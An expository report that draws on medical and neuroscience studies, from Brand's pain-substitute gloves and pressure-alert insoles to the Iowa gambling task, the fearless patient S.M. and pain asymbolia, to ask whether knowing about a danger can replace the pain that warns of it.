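Brand concluded from the hums and lights that a signal that does not hurt cannot change what people do, but the man with the screwdriver ignored the noise because the glove had often given false alarms. Brand does not report how many alarms were false. He also had no comparison group and gives no count of injuries, so even if his memory was accurate twenty years later, the gloves may have prevented some wounds without his knowing.

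The shock, by contrast, tested pain that a person can switch off. Some invented scores, where higher is worse, show how Charles might have weighed his options. Suppose that leaving the bolt alone scores 5, because the motorcycle stays broken. If he carries on, further shocks score 10, and he also risks an injury. That risk adds p × L, where p is the chance that the alarm is right and L is how bad the injury would seem to him. If he unplugs the wire, he takes the same risk but replaces the shocks with the bother of reaching under his shirt, which scores 0.5.

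| Situation | Stop | Carry on with shocks | Unplug and carry on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm usually false, injury matters (p = 0.1, L = 20) | 5 | 12 | 2.5 |
| Alarm usually right, injury matters (p = 0.9, L = 20) | 5 | 28 | 18.5 |
| Alarm usually right, injury hardly matters (p = 0.9, L = 3) | 5 | 12.7 | 3.2 |

When he cannot unplug the wire, stopping is his best choice in every row. Brand's argument is strong here because pain that nobody can switch off protects even a person who doubts the danger or doesn't much care about it. If he can unplug the wire, he does so when he distrusts the alarm or when the injury hardly matters to him. But if the alarm is usually right and he cares about the injury, he still stops. Charles's behaviour therefore doesn't show that every alarm fails if its user can switch it off, since he may have had good reason to doubt this one.

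He also reconnected the wire afterwards, so he still wanted the protection. The shock did interrupt him, which gave him a moment to think.

Patients also felt the shock in the armpit, although the danger was to the hand, and Brand thought such a jolt had no link to the patient's sense of self. He could not test whether the location mattered apart from the patients' ability to stop the shocks, because every patient who got them felt them in the armpit and could disconnect the wire.

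Training might have helped. *Sensory substitution for space gloves and for space robots* describes force sensors on the palm of an astronaut's glove that drive an electrical belt around the waist. With training, people come to feel these signals as if they came from the missing receptors. In the prosthetic hand built by Xie and colleagues, the electrodes sat on parts of the stump that the amputees felt as their missing fingers, so the tingle seemed to come from the corresponding finger. Neither system shows that people care more about a warning when they feel it in the right place, and Brand's main concern was whether they cared.

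Brand's contrast between task-oriented and self-oriented people is too sharp, since people with working pain also carry on when it matters enough, as Bill Walton did in the playoffs. But the contrast does fit an old man Brand saw in a New Guinea village. When a woman dropped a yam into a charcoal fire, the man reached into the hot coals to get it for her. He had no fingers left, and fresh blisters covered the stubs. Brand lectured him about looking after his hands, but he didn't seem to care. Unlike Charles, he couldn't blame a faulty alarm, because he could see the fire.

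### Insoles with a better alarm

By 2014 engineers could give patients a sensor system that added up pressure over time, which Brand's team had lacked. Abbott, Chatwin and colleagues (2019), in *Innovative intelligent insole system reduces diabetic foot ulcer recurrence at plantar sites*, tested one in people with diabetes who had lost feeling in their feet and had recently had an ulcer on the sole. All of them wore pressure-sensing insoles linked to a watch for up to 18 months. The researchers randomly chose which patients' watches would give alerts.

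*An intelligent insole system with personalised digital feedback reduces foot pressures* (Chatwin, Abbott and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that used painless alerts to warn patients about pressure on their feet. Each insole had eight sensors, which took eight readings a second. Every minute, the system checked each sensor's readings from the previous 15 minutes. If at least 95 percent had reached 35 millimetres of mercury, roughly the pressure that stops blood reaching the skin through its smallest vessels, the patient's watch vibrated, made a sound and showed the spot in red on a map of the foot. The patient was supposed to walk around for two minutes. If that did not clear the alert, the patient was supposed to sit down and take the weight off the foot, and then check the shoe for tightness or stray objects. The watch repeated the alert until the pressure came off.

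The foot needed slightly more than 45 seconds without load, or 5 percent of 15 minutes, to clear the alert. In normal walking each foot is in the air about 40 percent of the time, so a two-minute walk would give it 48 seconds. This may be why patients reported very few alerts while walking. They more often set the watch off by driving, standing still, or sitting with their feet tucked under a chair.

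Ninety people agreed to take part, and Abbott and colleagues compared 58 of them.

| | No alerts | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 26 | 32 |
| Total days of follow-up | 8,638 | 11,835 |
| New ulcers | 10 | 4 |
| New ulcers per person per year | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| Patients who got an ulcer | 6 (23 percent) | 4 (12.5 percent) |

The rate of new ulcers was 71 percent lower with alerts, though the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 91 percent. The result looks weaker when patients are counted instead of ulcers. Six of the 26 patients without alerts developed ulcers, compared with four of the 32 with alerts, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.29). Some patients without alerts must have had more than one ulcer, and the same person's ulcers are likely to share causes, so the count of patients is the safer guide. Orpyx, which makes the insoles, paid for part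 of the study.

The patients could choose how long to wear the insoles. Chatwin and colleagues left out four people whose devices recorded too little and eight who hardly wore them. The remaining patients wore the insoles for 6.0 hours a day with alerts and 6.8 without, a difference that could be due to chance. Even these patients had no protection for about ten of their 16 waking hours, but the alerts did not lead many of them to take the insoles off. Their wearing time was not unusual. *Adherence and Wearing Time of Prescribed Footwear among People at Risk* cites studies in which patients wore ordinary protective shoes for about half of the waking day.

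Unlike Brand's patients, who got bored with their signals, these patients seem to have learned from theirs. For about 16 weeks, both groups had a similar number of spells of high pressure per hour, but after that the group with alerts had fewer for the rest of the study. Chatwin and colleagues think that the patients had learned which positions set off the watch and avoided them in advance. But total time at high pressure did not differ significantly between the groups, so it is not certain that avoiding these positions prevented the ulcers. Some of the 14 patients who withdrew may have found the alerts tiresome, although some had other reasons, such as trouble with the touchscreen or too many appointments.

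A repeated alert is a nuisance even if it doesn't hurt. In the learning rule, a nuisance gives an r slightly below zero, and many small penalties can teach someone not to tuck their feet under a chair. So the trial does not show that information alone was enough, though it does count against Brand's claim that the signal has to hurt.

### Why the insoles did better

The insoles warned people about a slower kind of harm. Tissue dies only after its blood supply has been low for a while, so an alarm that takes 15 minutes to go off is still useful, and the patient only has to move a foot. A hand on a wrench can be injured in seconds, and Charles would have had to stop turning the bolt. An alarm that takes 15 minutes would not help someone who steps on a nail either. Brand may still be right about tools and hot pans.

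Brand also judged his system more harshly than Abbott and colleagues judged theirs. He gave up on the gloves because patients overrode them, whereas Abbott and colleagues counted ulcers. The insoles would also have failed by Brand's standard, since patients left them off for most of the day and kept setting off alerts when they wore them. But an alarm that people obey some of the time can still prevent some injuries.

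Setting the threshold is still difficult. The insoles' 35 millimetres of mercury is a little under 5 kilopascals (kPa), not far below the steady pressure that had injured the pig. Several studies in *Plantar pressure thresholds as a strategy to prevent diabetic foot ulcers* use a threshold of 200 kPa. The lower threshold is for constant pressure, while the higher one is better suited to the peak pressure of a step. No single threshold covers both, which was one of the problems that made Brand's sensors fail.

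### Later trials

Hochlenert, Bogoclu and colleagues (2025), in *Sensor-Assisted Wound Therapy in Plantar Diabetic Foot Ulcer Treatment*, dealt with the switch by building sensors into dressings and casts that patients could not remove. Patients who already had an ulcer got a smartwatch warning when the pressure went above 125 kPa. A comparison group had the same dressings and sensors, but neither they nor their therapists saw the readings. Median healing time was 40.5 days with the warnings and 266 days without them, although both groups walked about 1,800 steps a day.

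That difference is very large, but the trial had only 20 participants, three of whom withdrew. The staff and a telemedicine centre also received the warnings, so the patients may have healed faster because somebody else acted on them. Ehtemam, Salehinejad and colleagues reviewed 23 studies of wearable devices, including both of these trials, in *Wearable Technologies for Diabetic Foot Ulcer Monitoring and Risk Prediction*. They found that most of the evidence came from small, short studies, and that 12 of the 23 did not follow patients over time.

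A trial would need about 200 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference as large as the one between 23 and 12.5 percent of patients. A new trial called WIREDUP will enrol 400 people whose ulcers healed within the past year, according to Vascular News' *WIREDUP trial set to test patient-facing app for diabetic foot ulcer prevention*. Half will get a custom insole with pressure and temperature sensors and alerts on their phones, and half will get a custom insole without them. Clinical Trials Finder's *WIREDUP* page gives 22 April 2026 as the start date. Nurses employed by Orpyx will also check the sensor data every week and contact patients who are having trouble, so if the sensor group does better, it will be hard to tell whether the alerts or the nurses made the difference.

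Brand's own book gives a reason to take the nurses seriously. Dr John Davidson ran a diabetic clinic in Atlanta that treated more than 10,000 people a year, and he doubted that loss of feeling caused many foot injuries. To check, he hired a podiatrist and had every patient take off their shoes and socks at each visit. He found that 150 of his patients had had amputations the year before, mostly without his knowing. Once the podiatrist was catching sores early, the amputation rate fell by half. Davidson had no comparison group either, and the podiatrist found sores only after they had formed. But patients only had to come to their appointments, and did not have to feel anything or respond to an alarm.

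Engineers can also take the decision away from the patient without hurting anyone. *Intelligent plantar pressure offloading for the prevention of diabetic foot ulcers* describes a shoe designed to shift pressure away from overloaded parts of the foot by itself, though trials still have to show that it works. Xie and colleagues' prosthetic hand has a reflex that likewise opens the hand by itself, but they did not test what happens when the wearer wants to hold on. They consider this essential in daily life, since people sometimes have good reason to keep hold of a hot object, such as a pan of boiling water they are carrying past a child.

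### Pedro's warm spot

The sensitive spot on Pedro's palm protected his hand for fifteen years, far longer than any of Brand's gloves lasted. Brand's heat images showed that the spot was six degrees warmer than the rest of the hand, warm enough to keep out the leprosy bacteria. Pedro eventually told the staff at Carville that a doctor had once burned a birthmark off the spot. The operation had left a tangle of arteries under the skin, which kept supplying extra blood.

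Pedro reached for things with the edge of his hand first. The spot could protect his fingers only if he chose to test each cup with it, and he was as free to skip the test as Charles was to disconnect the wire. Pedro kept his hand despite that freedom, so Brand's claim that freedom of choice makes any such system fail is too strong.

Pedro's alarm was better than the glove in several ways. It did not wear out or give false alarms, and he felt the warning in the hand that was in danger. He tested the cup before he started, so a warning did not interrupt him partway through a task. A cup that was too hot presumably hurt the spot, so the occasional mistake would have reminded him why he tested.

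Pedro is only one man, and Brand remembered him because his hand had survived. Brand could have learned more by giving other patients a small thermometer to hold against each cup, since it would have shown them how hot the cup was without hurting them.

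## Brain-injured patients who can state the danger and do not avoid it

Brand thought that some of his patients knew they were harming themselves and did not care enough to stop. Some people with brain damage have a similar problem, although they can feel pain. They can say which choice is bad for them, and then they make it. Their cases are relevant to the idea that knowing about a danger does not protect people who feel no emotional urgency to avoid it.

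The neurologist Antonio Damasio studied people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the front of the brain. Some had been intelligent, creative and successful before the damage. Afterward, their intellect was largely intact, but they made very poor decisions about their lives and their dealings with other people.

Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1994), in *Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex*, describe one such patient, E.V.R. He often decided against his own interests and did not learn from his mistakes. Yet he had a perfect score on a card-sorting test in which the rule keeps changing, and his solutions to social problems and ethical dilemmas described to him in words were comparable to other people's.

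### Four decks of cards

Ordinary tests did not detect E.V.R.'s problem, so the Iowa team invented a game that might, now known as the Iowa gambling task. The player gets a $2,000 loan of play money and picks cards one at a time from any of four decks. Every card pays something, and some also carry a fine. The goal is to make as much money as possible, and the player doesn't know that the game will end after 100 cards.

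| Deck | Pay per card | Fines in ten cards | Total fines | Net result of ten cards | Expected value per card |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | 5, of $150 to $350 | $1,250 | −$250 | −$25 |
| B | $100 | 1, of $1,250 | $1,250 | −$250 | −$25 |
| C | $50 | 5, of $25 to $75 | $250 | +$250 | +$25 |
| D | $50 | 1, of $250 | $250 | +$250 | +$25 |

The sizes of the fines come from a later review, *Decision-making and performance in the Iowa Gambling Task*. In deck B, every card pays $100 and one in ten also takes away $1,250. The expected value is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × (100 − 1,250) = 90 − 115, or a loss of $25 a card. Deck D's expected value is 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × (50 − 250) = 45 − 20, or a gain of $25 a card. A player who took cards only from A or B would use up the loan after about 80 cards, while one who took them only from C or D would finish with about $4,500.

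When Bechara and colleagues asked healthy people with high IQs and good memories to think aloud and keep track of the fines, these players could not calculate the net result for each deck. Players therefore have to form a rough idea of which decks are risky.

The 44 healthy adults in the first study tried all the decks and at first went back to A and B, probably because those paid more, but they gradually moved to C and D. Nine people with damage in other parts of the brain did the same. E.V.R. and patients like him started in the same way but kept returning to A and B. When the team tested E.V.R. again a month later, again the next day, and again six months after that, he had not improved, whereas the healthy players had.

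After a large fine, the patients avoided the deck for a while, as everyone did, but they returned after a few more cards. In a version that reversed the timing, with an immediate penalty and a later reward, the penalty seemed to influence them more. Bechara and colleagues concluded that the patients were guided by whatever was about to happen, good or bad.

The researchers chose these patients partly because they already made bad decisions. The game therefore detected a problem the researchers knew about, but the study can't show how often this kind of damage causes it.

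### Knowing the bad decks and choosing them

In *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (1997), the Iowa team tested whether players need to understand the game to play it well. Ten healthy people and six patients with frontal damage played while electrodes measured their skin conductance, which rises with slight sweating and is a common sign of emotional arousal. The team examined skin conductance in the five seconds before each choice. They also stopped the game after 20 cards, and then after every ten, to ask players what they knew and how they felt about it.

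The healthy players went through four stages. At first they had not been fined. By about the tenth card they had, but they said they had no idea what was going on. By about card 50 they had a hunch that decks A and B were riskier. By about card 80, seven of the ten could explain which decks were bad and why.

The healthy players began to sweat before picking from A or B during the second stage, when they still said they knew nothing. They also began to choose the good decks more often. The three who never worked out a full explanation still played well.

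None of the patients reported a hunch or sweated before a risky choice. Three of the six still worked out which decks were bad, but they kept choosing from them.

Those three patients could accurately state the danger, which they had learned from their own recent losses. They could take their time over each card, so slow reactions do not explain their choices. No other task distracted them, and choosing well did not require knowing anything hidden about their bodies. Of the six explanations, missing affective urgency fits them best.

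Healthy people can also knowingly choose badly. Some who described themselves as risk-takers took more cards from the bad decks, but they sweated before choosing. Unlike the patients, who apparently had no warning feeling, they seem to have had one and overridden it, much as Bill Walton played on a foot that hurt.

### The somatic marker hypothesis

The Iowa team explains this with the somatic marker hypothesis. "Somatic" means "of the body", and a somatic marker is an emotional reaction, felt or unfelt, that experience has attached to a kind of choice.

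If a player loses $1,250 on deck B and his heart jumps, then according to the hypothesis, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex stores a link between that kind of situation and that kind of reaction. When he next considers deck B, the link brings back some of the reaction. His body may actually respond again, or the brain areas that represent the body may behave as if it had. Either way, the deck now seems bad, so he can drop it quickly and reason only about the remaining options.

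Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex would break the link. The patient could still remember the fines and work out that the deck is a poor one, but he would have no reaction to that knowledge. He would have to act on the calculation alone, while the deck still offered another $100.

This would explain much of what Brand saw. James knew that he had lost parts of his legs because of sharp and hot things. If that knowledge did not make him uneasy, the need to loosen a nut could easily outweigh the danger.

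### How much healthy players know

The psychologists Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that the healthy players had known more than they said. People often leave things out when they answer a broad question, especially if they are unsure. Maia and McClelland put the original questions to 20 students and a much more detailed questionnaire to another 20. The second group had to rate each deck, estimate its average result and say which deck they would choose if they could have only one. They also estimated what each deck paid, how many cards in ten carried a fine and how large the average fine was. From these last answers Maia and McClelland calculated the net result each student should expect:

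net result = pay − (fines in ten cards ÷ 10) × average fine.

A student who remembers the figures for deck B exactly would get 100 − (1 ÷ 10) × 1,250 = −25. One who remembers the fine as $800 would get +20, which is wrong but still below the +25 for deck D. Any remembered fine above $750 gives D the higher result.

The students who answered the original questions reproduced the significant 1997 results, playing well before they could fully explain the game. But among those given the detailed questionnaire, most could identify a good deck on every measure at every interruption, starting with the one after card 20. Nearly all the students who were playing well could say which deck was best, and they usually had figures to support their answer. If anything, students were more reliable at identifying the best deck than at choosing it.

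Maia and McClelland also questioned what the sweating meant. In the original game, the bad decks have the most variable results as well as the worst, so a player may sweat because the outcome is uncertain. In another team's version, where the good decks were more variable, players sweated more before choosing from the good decks but still chose them.

Maia and McClelland's challenge to the patient evidence matters more for people without pain. They suggest that the patients have trouble dropping a preference that was once correct. Deck B pays $100 nine times before its first fine, so a sensible player begins by liking it. In an earlier experiment, people with damage to the lower frontal lobes learned to touch one pattern on a screen and leave another alone. When the experimenters swapped the scoring, the patients could report the change but did not adapt to it. Fellows and Farah rearranged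 the cards so that the bad decks no longer looked good at the start, and patients with ventromedial damage then played about as well as healthy people.

If that is right, the patients still care about the future in general. They know that things have changed but carry on with what used to work. Someone who loses feeling in the hands is in a similar position after decades of safely picking up cups without looking. For someone born without pain, handling a hot pan always seems to go well, because it does not hurt at the time.

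Bechara, Damasio and colleagues replied in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* (2005) that the hypothesis requires an emotional signal, conscious or not, that helps a person act on what he knows, and that it had never depended on players being unaware. They thought Maia and McClelland had strengthened the case, since healthy students who knew the best deck did not always choose it. They argued that switching requires a signal to stop doing what has worked, and that this signal is itself a somatic marker. They added that many of their patients do very well on the card-sorting test, which also requires people to abandon an old response when the rule changes.

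The reply cites an analysis suggesting that the patients' choices follow the latest outcome, whereas other people's choices reflect all past outcomes. The learning rule from the start of this report illustrates the difference. With a learning rate of 0.5, which gives recent cards heavy weight, V is about 100 after nine cards from deck B at $100 each. The $1,250 fine drops it to about −525, but three ordinary cards later it is back up to about 22. With a learning rate of 0.1, the fine takes V to about −60, and three ordinary cards later it is still negative, at about −17. A player with the higher learning rate can therefore say that deck B once cost him $1,250 and still find it attractive.

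Bechara and colleagues also asked why, if conscious knowledge makes healthy people sweat, the patients who had that knowledge did not. Maia and McClelland had already suggested that the damage might disconnect what a person knows from both his actions and his bodily reactions. Sweating would then be another effect of the knowledge and would not itself steer the choice. The card game cannot distinguish this account from one in which sweating does steer the choice, because both predict patients who know, do not sweat and choose badly.

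### Later tests of the card game

Maia and McClelland did not measure skin conductance, so they could not tell whether the sweating came before the knowledge. In *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge* (2013), Fernie and Tunney repeated the experiment, this time measuring skin conductance. The 32 participants, mostly postgraduates at Nottingham, played for real money. They heard a recorded shout with each win and another a second later with the amount lost.

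Most participants knew enough to guide their choices after about 40 cards. Before that point, their sweating before a choice did not differ between the good and bad decks, and only those who showed knowledge of the game sweated more after fines from the bad decks than after fines from the good ones. Perhaps the people who reacted more strongly to losses learned faster, or perhaps those who paid closer attention both reacted more strongly and learned faster.

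Fernie and Tunney point out that the difference in advance sweating between decks in the 1997 study was never statistically significant, even among the healthy players. The later experiments they survey had mixed results. One team did find early sweating that differed between the decks. Another found that people who sweated more before choosing from the bad decks played better, as did people with more accurate knowledge, but the two measures were unrelated. Some people with amnesia have learned to choose well when the result follows each card without a long delay, so good play may not always require facts that a person can recall.

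Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence (2006) write in their review of the hypothesis that most of the evidence for it comes from the card game. The Iowa team says the main support is work done before the game, with patients who had normal intelligence but blunted emotional reactions. Poor play is also not specific to ventromedial damage. *Dissociable processes underlying decisions in the Iowa Gambling Task* lists reports of it after damage to three other parts of the brain, and the Iowa team agrees that people with poor working memory may do badly for reasons unrelated to emotion.

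The claim that unconscious feelings steer healthy players before they know anything now looks weak. The observation that a few patients knew which decks were bad and still chose them has held up better, since Maia and McClelland accept it and dispute only its cause. But the evidence for it is limited, because it comes from three people playing for imitation money.

### S.M. and the snakes

A woman known as S.M. is a more direct case. She has damage to both amygdalae, small structures in the temporal lobes that help to set off fear. Her intelligence, memory and language are normal. Feinstein, Adolphs and colleagues tried to frighten her when she was 44, as described in *The Human Amygdala and the Induction and Experience of Fear* (2011).

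S.M. had told the researchers for years that she "hates" snakes and spiders and "tries to avoid them". When they took her to an exotic pet shop, she went straight to the snakes. An employee offered to let her hold one, and she held it for more than three minutes, rubbed its scales and touched its tongue, and kept saying, "This is so cool!" She never rated her fear above 2 on a scale from 0 to 10.

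She then asked 15 times to touch the larger, more dangerous snakes, although the employee repeatedly told her that they could bite. She also reached for a tarantula, and somebody had to stop her. When the researchers asked why she would touch something she knew was dangerous and claimed to hate, she said she was overcome with "curiosity".

Feinstein and colleagues considered whether S.M. felt safe because the shop was full of staff, but they report that she had behaved similarly when she came across a large snake outdoors. Neither forgetfulness nor ignorance explains why she asked again, because an employee had told her seconds earlier that this particular snake could bite her. This is true even if she had little experience of snakes when she said she avoids them.

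The researchers also took her to a haunted house, where she led a group of strangers through the dark corridors and startled one of the monsters by poking it in the head. She rated her fear at 0 throughout, although she said she was excited. She watched ten frightening film clips with little or no fear and remarked that most people would probably be scared. For three months, she rated 50 emotion words whenever a handheld computer prompted her at random times. Across 156 reports, "fearless" had the highest average rating. She did report other emotions, including anger and sadness.

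She has been held up at knifepoint and gunpoint, has received explicit death threats more than once, and nearly died in an act of domestic violence. Police reports support her account. Feinstein and colleagues say that she has great difficulty noticing threats as they develop and learning to stay away from them. She also lives in a poor area with a lot of crime, so neighbours with an intact amygdala face some of the same risks. During many of these events she showed no desperation or urgency, which points more clearly to the brain damage.

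Feinstein and colleagues thought that S.M. might still be frightened by a threat inside her body, such as the pain of a heart attack, because the brainstem could set off that kind of fear without the amygdala. In 2013, Feinstein and a larger team reported that S.M. was indeed afraid when she inhaled carbon dioxide, which produces a feeling of suffocation.

The Psychologist asked whether people with this damage feel fear as others do, and noted that S.M. talks about fear appropriately and recognises it in others. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux told Nature (2013) that plenty of evidence showed the amygdala contributes to the body's response to threats, but very little showed that it creates the conscious feeling of fear.

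The carbon dioxide result shows that S.M. can feel urgent alarm, but the sight of a dangerous animal, as in the pet shop, does not set it off. People without pain seem to have nearly the opposite problem. Sights and sounds can presumably still frighten them, as when blood upset the British girl who stopped biting her fingers, but damage to their own tissue raises no alarm.

### Facts without fear, and fear without facts

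S.M.'s behaviour in the shop could mean that her knowledge was shallow. A 1995 experiment by the Iowa team addresses this by separating what a person learns about a danger from how the body comes to respond to it. In *Double dissociation of conditioning and declarative knowledge*, Bechara, Tranel and colleagues showed three patients coloured slides and followed one colour with a startling blast of noise. Healthy people soon sweat when they see that colour alone, which psychologists call a conditioned response, and they can also say which colour came with the noise.

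| Damage on both sides of the brain | Learned the facts | Body learned to respond |
|---|---|---|
| Amygdala | Yes | No |
| Hippocampus, which is needed for new memories of facts and events | No | Yes |
| Both | No | No |

The patient with hippocampal damage showed the reverse pattern to the patient with amygdala damage. This result, called a double dissociation, is good evidence that the two kinds of learning depend on partly separate systems. If only the patient with amygdala damage had been tested, the bodily response might just have been harder to learn, and so the first to be lost after any brain damage. Difficulty alone cannot explain both patterns. The patient with amygdala damage was probably S.M., since Feinstein and colleagues cite earlier work showing that she fails to develop this response.

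A person who knows that a stove burns may therefore have no bodily reaction to seeing one. People without pain could also lack this reaction, even with intact brains, because nothing unpleasant ever followed the sight of a stove. Their amygdala would be like a healthy one in an experiment where the loud noise was never switched on. Because they can hear, they could presumably still learn to fear a colour that came before a loud noise. A threat described in words can also make a healthy person's body respond, though this doesn't establish how far the response protects people.

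The same kind of experiment shows a problem with the comparison with the frontal patients. In later work, ten people with ventromedial damage learned to sweat at the colour that came before the noise. They lack a warning reaction when they weigh a deck with uncertain gains and losses, but they can acquire one to a simple signal that is reliably followed by something nasty. A red-hot ring on a cooker is more like the coloured slide than the card game. The card game may be a better model for decisions such as whether to walk another mile on a numb foot, where serious harm is possible but rare.

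### Patients who still feel pain

S.M. and the frontal patients would feel pain if they touched a hot pan. S.M.'s case therefore concerns the moments before contact, when fear keeps most people from reaching for the snake. She lacks that fear, but pain would still make her let go if the snake bit her. James did not feel pain, and it is unclear how much fear he felt.

Her case shows that a person with accurate knowledge, a fresh warning and normal intelligence can approach a danger because the warning does not frighten her, but it does not show that people without pain approach dangers for the same reason. They might dread burns and infections as much as anyone, having spent months in hospital with them, and get hurt because they did not notice the contact. Miss C., for example, was looking out of the window when the radiator burned her.

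S.M. also felt strongly drawn to the snakes. Feinstein and colleagues note that monkeys with amygdala damage show similar excessive approach behaviour. By contrast, someone who feels no pain may be as wary as anyone else until a job needs doing. The New Guinea man who ran on a dislocated ankle comes closer to S.M., but nobody recorded whether he feared losing the leg.

If a lack of fear were enough to cause the injuries that Brand saw, S.M. should have burns and neglected wounds like Tanya's. Feinstein and colleagues instead report assaults and threats. They asked about frightening events, so they may have missed minor injuries, but researchers had studied her for two decades and would probably have noticed ulcers down to the bone. Her ability to feel pain may have protected her from such wounds, even though it did not lead her to avoid dangerous people.

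S.M.'s history also weakens the idea that pain, once felt, is enough to teach caution. She has had pain all her life, and must have learned from some of it, but Feinstein and colleagues say that she returns to situations she should avoid. In the terms of the learning rule, r is negative for her as it is for other people, but it seems to affect her later choices less than it should. She may fail to store the lesson or fail to feel it in time, and her case doesn't let us tell which.

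Brand's patients would be better compared with patients who feel pain without finding it unpleasant, because those patients lack part of the pain itself. Researchers could also measure skin conductance in people born without pain as they reach for a pan they know is hot. If these people sweated as much as others do, a lack of fear could not be the main reason they get burned.

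## Pain that is felt but does not bother: pain asymbolia

A few people with brain damage say that a pinprick hurts but don't pull their hand away, and some smile. Neurologists call this pain asymbolia. According to *Is Pain Asymbolia a Deficit or a Syndrome?* (Klein and Duval, 2023), the German doctor Finkelnburg introduced the word "asymbolia" in 1870 for the loss of the ability to understand signs. In 1928 Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel borrowed it for a patient who appeared to feel pain but was indifferent to it.

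### What the patients did

When Schilder and Stengel pricked one patient's palm, the patient laughed, said that it hurt, and held the hand out further. Another patient said in 1937 that a painful stimulus hurt a bit "but it doesn't bother me". *Pain Asymbolia is Not Pain* (Griffith and Kind, 2023) quotes these and other statements from the case reports.

The patients also failed to protect themselves from dangers that had not yet touched them. The philosopher David Bain (2014), in *Pains that Don't Hurt*, describes investigators who threatened patients with hammers, knives and needles and saw no fearful reaction. One man recognised the horn of an approaching lorry, did nothing, and was almost run over. Some patients put their fingers in flames.

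The most careful study, *Asymbolia for pain* (Berthier, Starkstein and Leiguarda, 1988), describes six patients, five with strokes and one with a haematoma (a collection of blood). Four had damage on the left side of the brain and two on the right, but all six had lost part of the insula, a region of cortex folded deep inside each side of the brain. The team included only alert patients who could perceive pain normally and had no dementia or psychiatric history.

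The team tested the six patients with heat, heavy pressure, pinpricks and overstretched joints. None of them pulled away, winced or got angry with the people hurting them. Five also ignored spoken threats. The failure to pull away is odd because the spinal cord organises the withdrawal reflex and the damage was in the brain, though the injured brain may have been suppressing the reflex.

Damasio's frontal patients did not sweat before picking from a bad deck, and the Iowa team blamed their choices on the missing reaction. Berthier's patients did sweat when something hurt them, and their hearts sped up, but they still did nothing, so a bodily reaction is evidently not enough to make a person act.

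Three of the six patients also received electric shocks of increasing strength. They first reported pain at an average of 5.1 milliamps, compared with 3.9 for five healthy people, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the gap between the first painful shock and the first unbearable one was more than 600 percent larger in the patients.

Such patients are very rare. The philosopher Nikola Grahek, who made the condition famous among philosophers, relied on six papers published between 1928 and 1998, each covering only a few patients. In another paper, from 1931, Schilder and Stengel described ten patients and attributed the condition to damage to the left parietal lobe, towards the back of the brain, although two of the ten had frontal damage. Five recovered.

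### A warning light that nobody obeys

A person with pain asymbolia is much like a driver who sees the oil light come on, knows what it means and keeps driving. The patient feels the pain at the right moment and can say what it is. By contrast, someone born unable to feel pain who has memorised "hot pans burn" gets no signal on touching one, and has to notice the danger and recall the rule unaided.

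| | Information about damage as it happens | Unpleasant feeling | Concern for the body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pain | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pain asymbolia | Yes | Apparently not | Apparently not |
| Painless alarm, such as the insoles for diabetic feet | Yes, for one kind of danger | Little or none | Yes |
| Memorised rule, in a person born without pain | No | No | Usually |

Several explanations for why knowledge fails do not apply to these patients. They had the information, and they were hardly inattentive while a doctor was asking whether the needle hurt. Slow reactions don't explain why someone leaves a hand in scalding water. A lack of emotional urgency fits best, but patients who ignore a raised hammer have lost more than the unpleasantness of pain. The condition therefore doesn't show what would happen to someone who lost only the unpleasantness and still cared about injury.

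### Whether they feel pain at all

Griffith and Kind doubt that the patients are in pain. Two of Schilder and Stengel's ten patients remembered being hurt but said they had not felt it. In a 1948 report by Rubins and Friedman, two patients insisted that a pinprick did not hurt even when it drew blood. The woman in the 1928 report said that a prick hurt, but that she didn't really know what it was and perhaps her heart hurt. Many of the patients also had aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage, so they may have misunderstood the question or chosen the wrong word.

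Duval and Klein (2025) reply in *Pain Asymbolia Is Probably Still Pain* that nearly every patient reported pain in at least some tests, and that some had no aphasia. They expect a patient to struggle to describe an experience that has changed since the stroke. Patients who never reported pain may not have had the condition. Duval and Klein also cite the more common experience of patients given morphine, who often say for a while that the pain is still there but no longer troubles them, although reports from people on large doses are not ideal evidence.

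Both sides agree that the patients can tell sharp from dull and know when a stimulus would normally hurt, but do not avoid it. This matters more than what to call the experience when considering whether knowledge can replace pain.

### Why pain makes people act

Grahek thought that pain has separable parts. A sensory part registers the location, severity and kind of damage, and an unpleasant part makes the person respond to it. On his account, damage to the insula keeps the unpleasant part from joining the sensory part.

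If the sensation and unpleasantness of pain are separable, someone should be able to feel the unpleasantness alone. Grahek cited one such case, reported by Ploner, Freund and Schnitzler (1999) in *Pain affect without pain sensation in a patient with a postcentral lesion*. They tested a 57-year-old man with laser pulses to the skin after a stroke and found that he felt the unpleasantness of pain without the sensation. Duval and Klein say that many readers think he simply felt pain that he could not locate.

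The larger problem, Bain argues, is that losing the unpleasant part of pain would explain why patients don't mind the needle, but not why they ignore the lorry. The learning rule leads to the same conclusion. These patients had felt ordinary pain for decades, so their V for touching a flame should have been close to −10 when the stroke happened. If the stroke had only set r to 0, the chance of touching a flame would be about 2 percent at first, 12 percent after one painless contact and 27 percent after two. The patients should have stayed cautious at first and lost their caution gradually through painless contacts, so they would have learned nothing from a hammer that never landed.

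Grahek could reply that the damage also cuts the emotional parts of the brain off from sight and hearing. The monkey neurons that respond to both painful heat and an approaching threat suggest that one injury could do this. Bain answers that patients also ignored spoken warnings, and a person who believes a warning can act on it without any special link between senses and emotions. Some patients may not have understood the warnings because of aphasia, which weakens this answer. But when an examiner told one of Rubins and Friedman's patients that a pinprick was going to hurt, she replied that it hadn't hurt, so she probably understood.

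Whether knowledge could replace the unpleasantness that Grahek says is missing in pain asymbolia depends on what that unpleasantness is. Bain takes Grahek to mean that it represents the stimulus as damaging. In that case, a doctor could supply it by saying "that flame is burning you", and the fact that patients ignored warnings counts against the account. If the unpleasantness is an emotional response, a warning cannot replace it, though it might cause a different emotion, such as fear.

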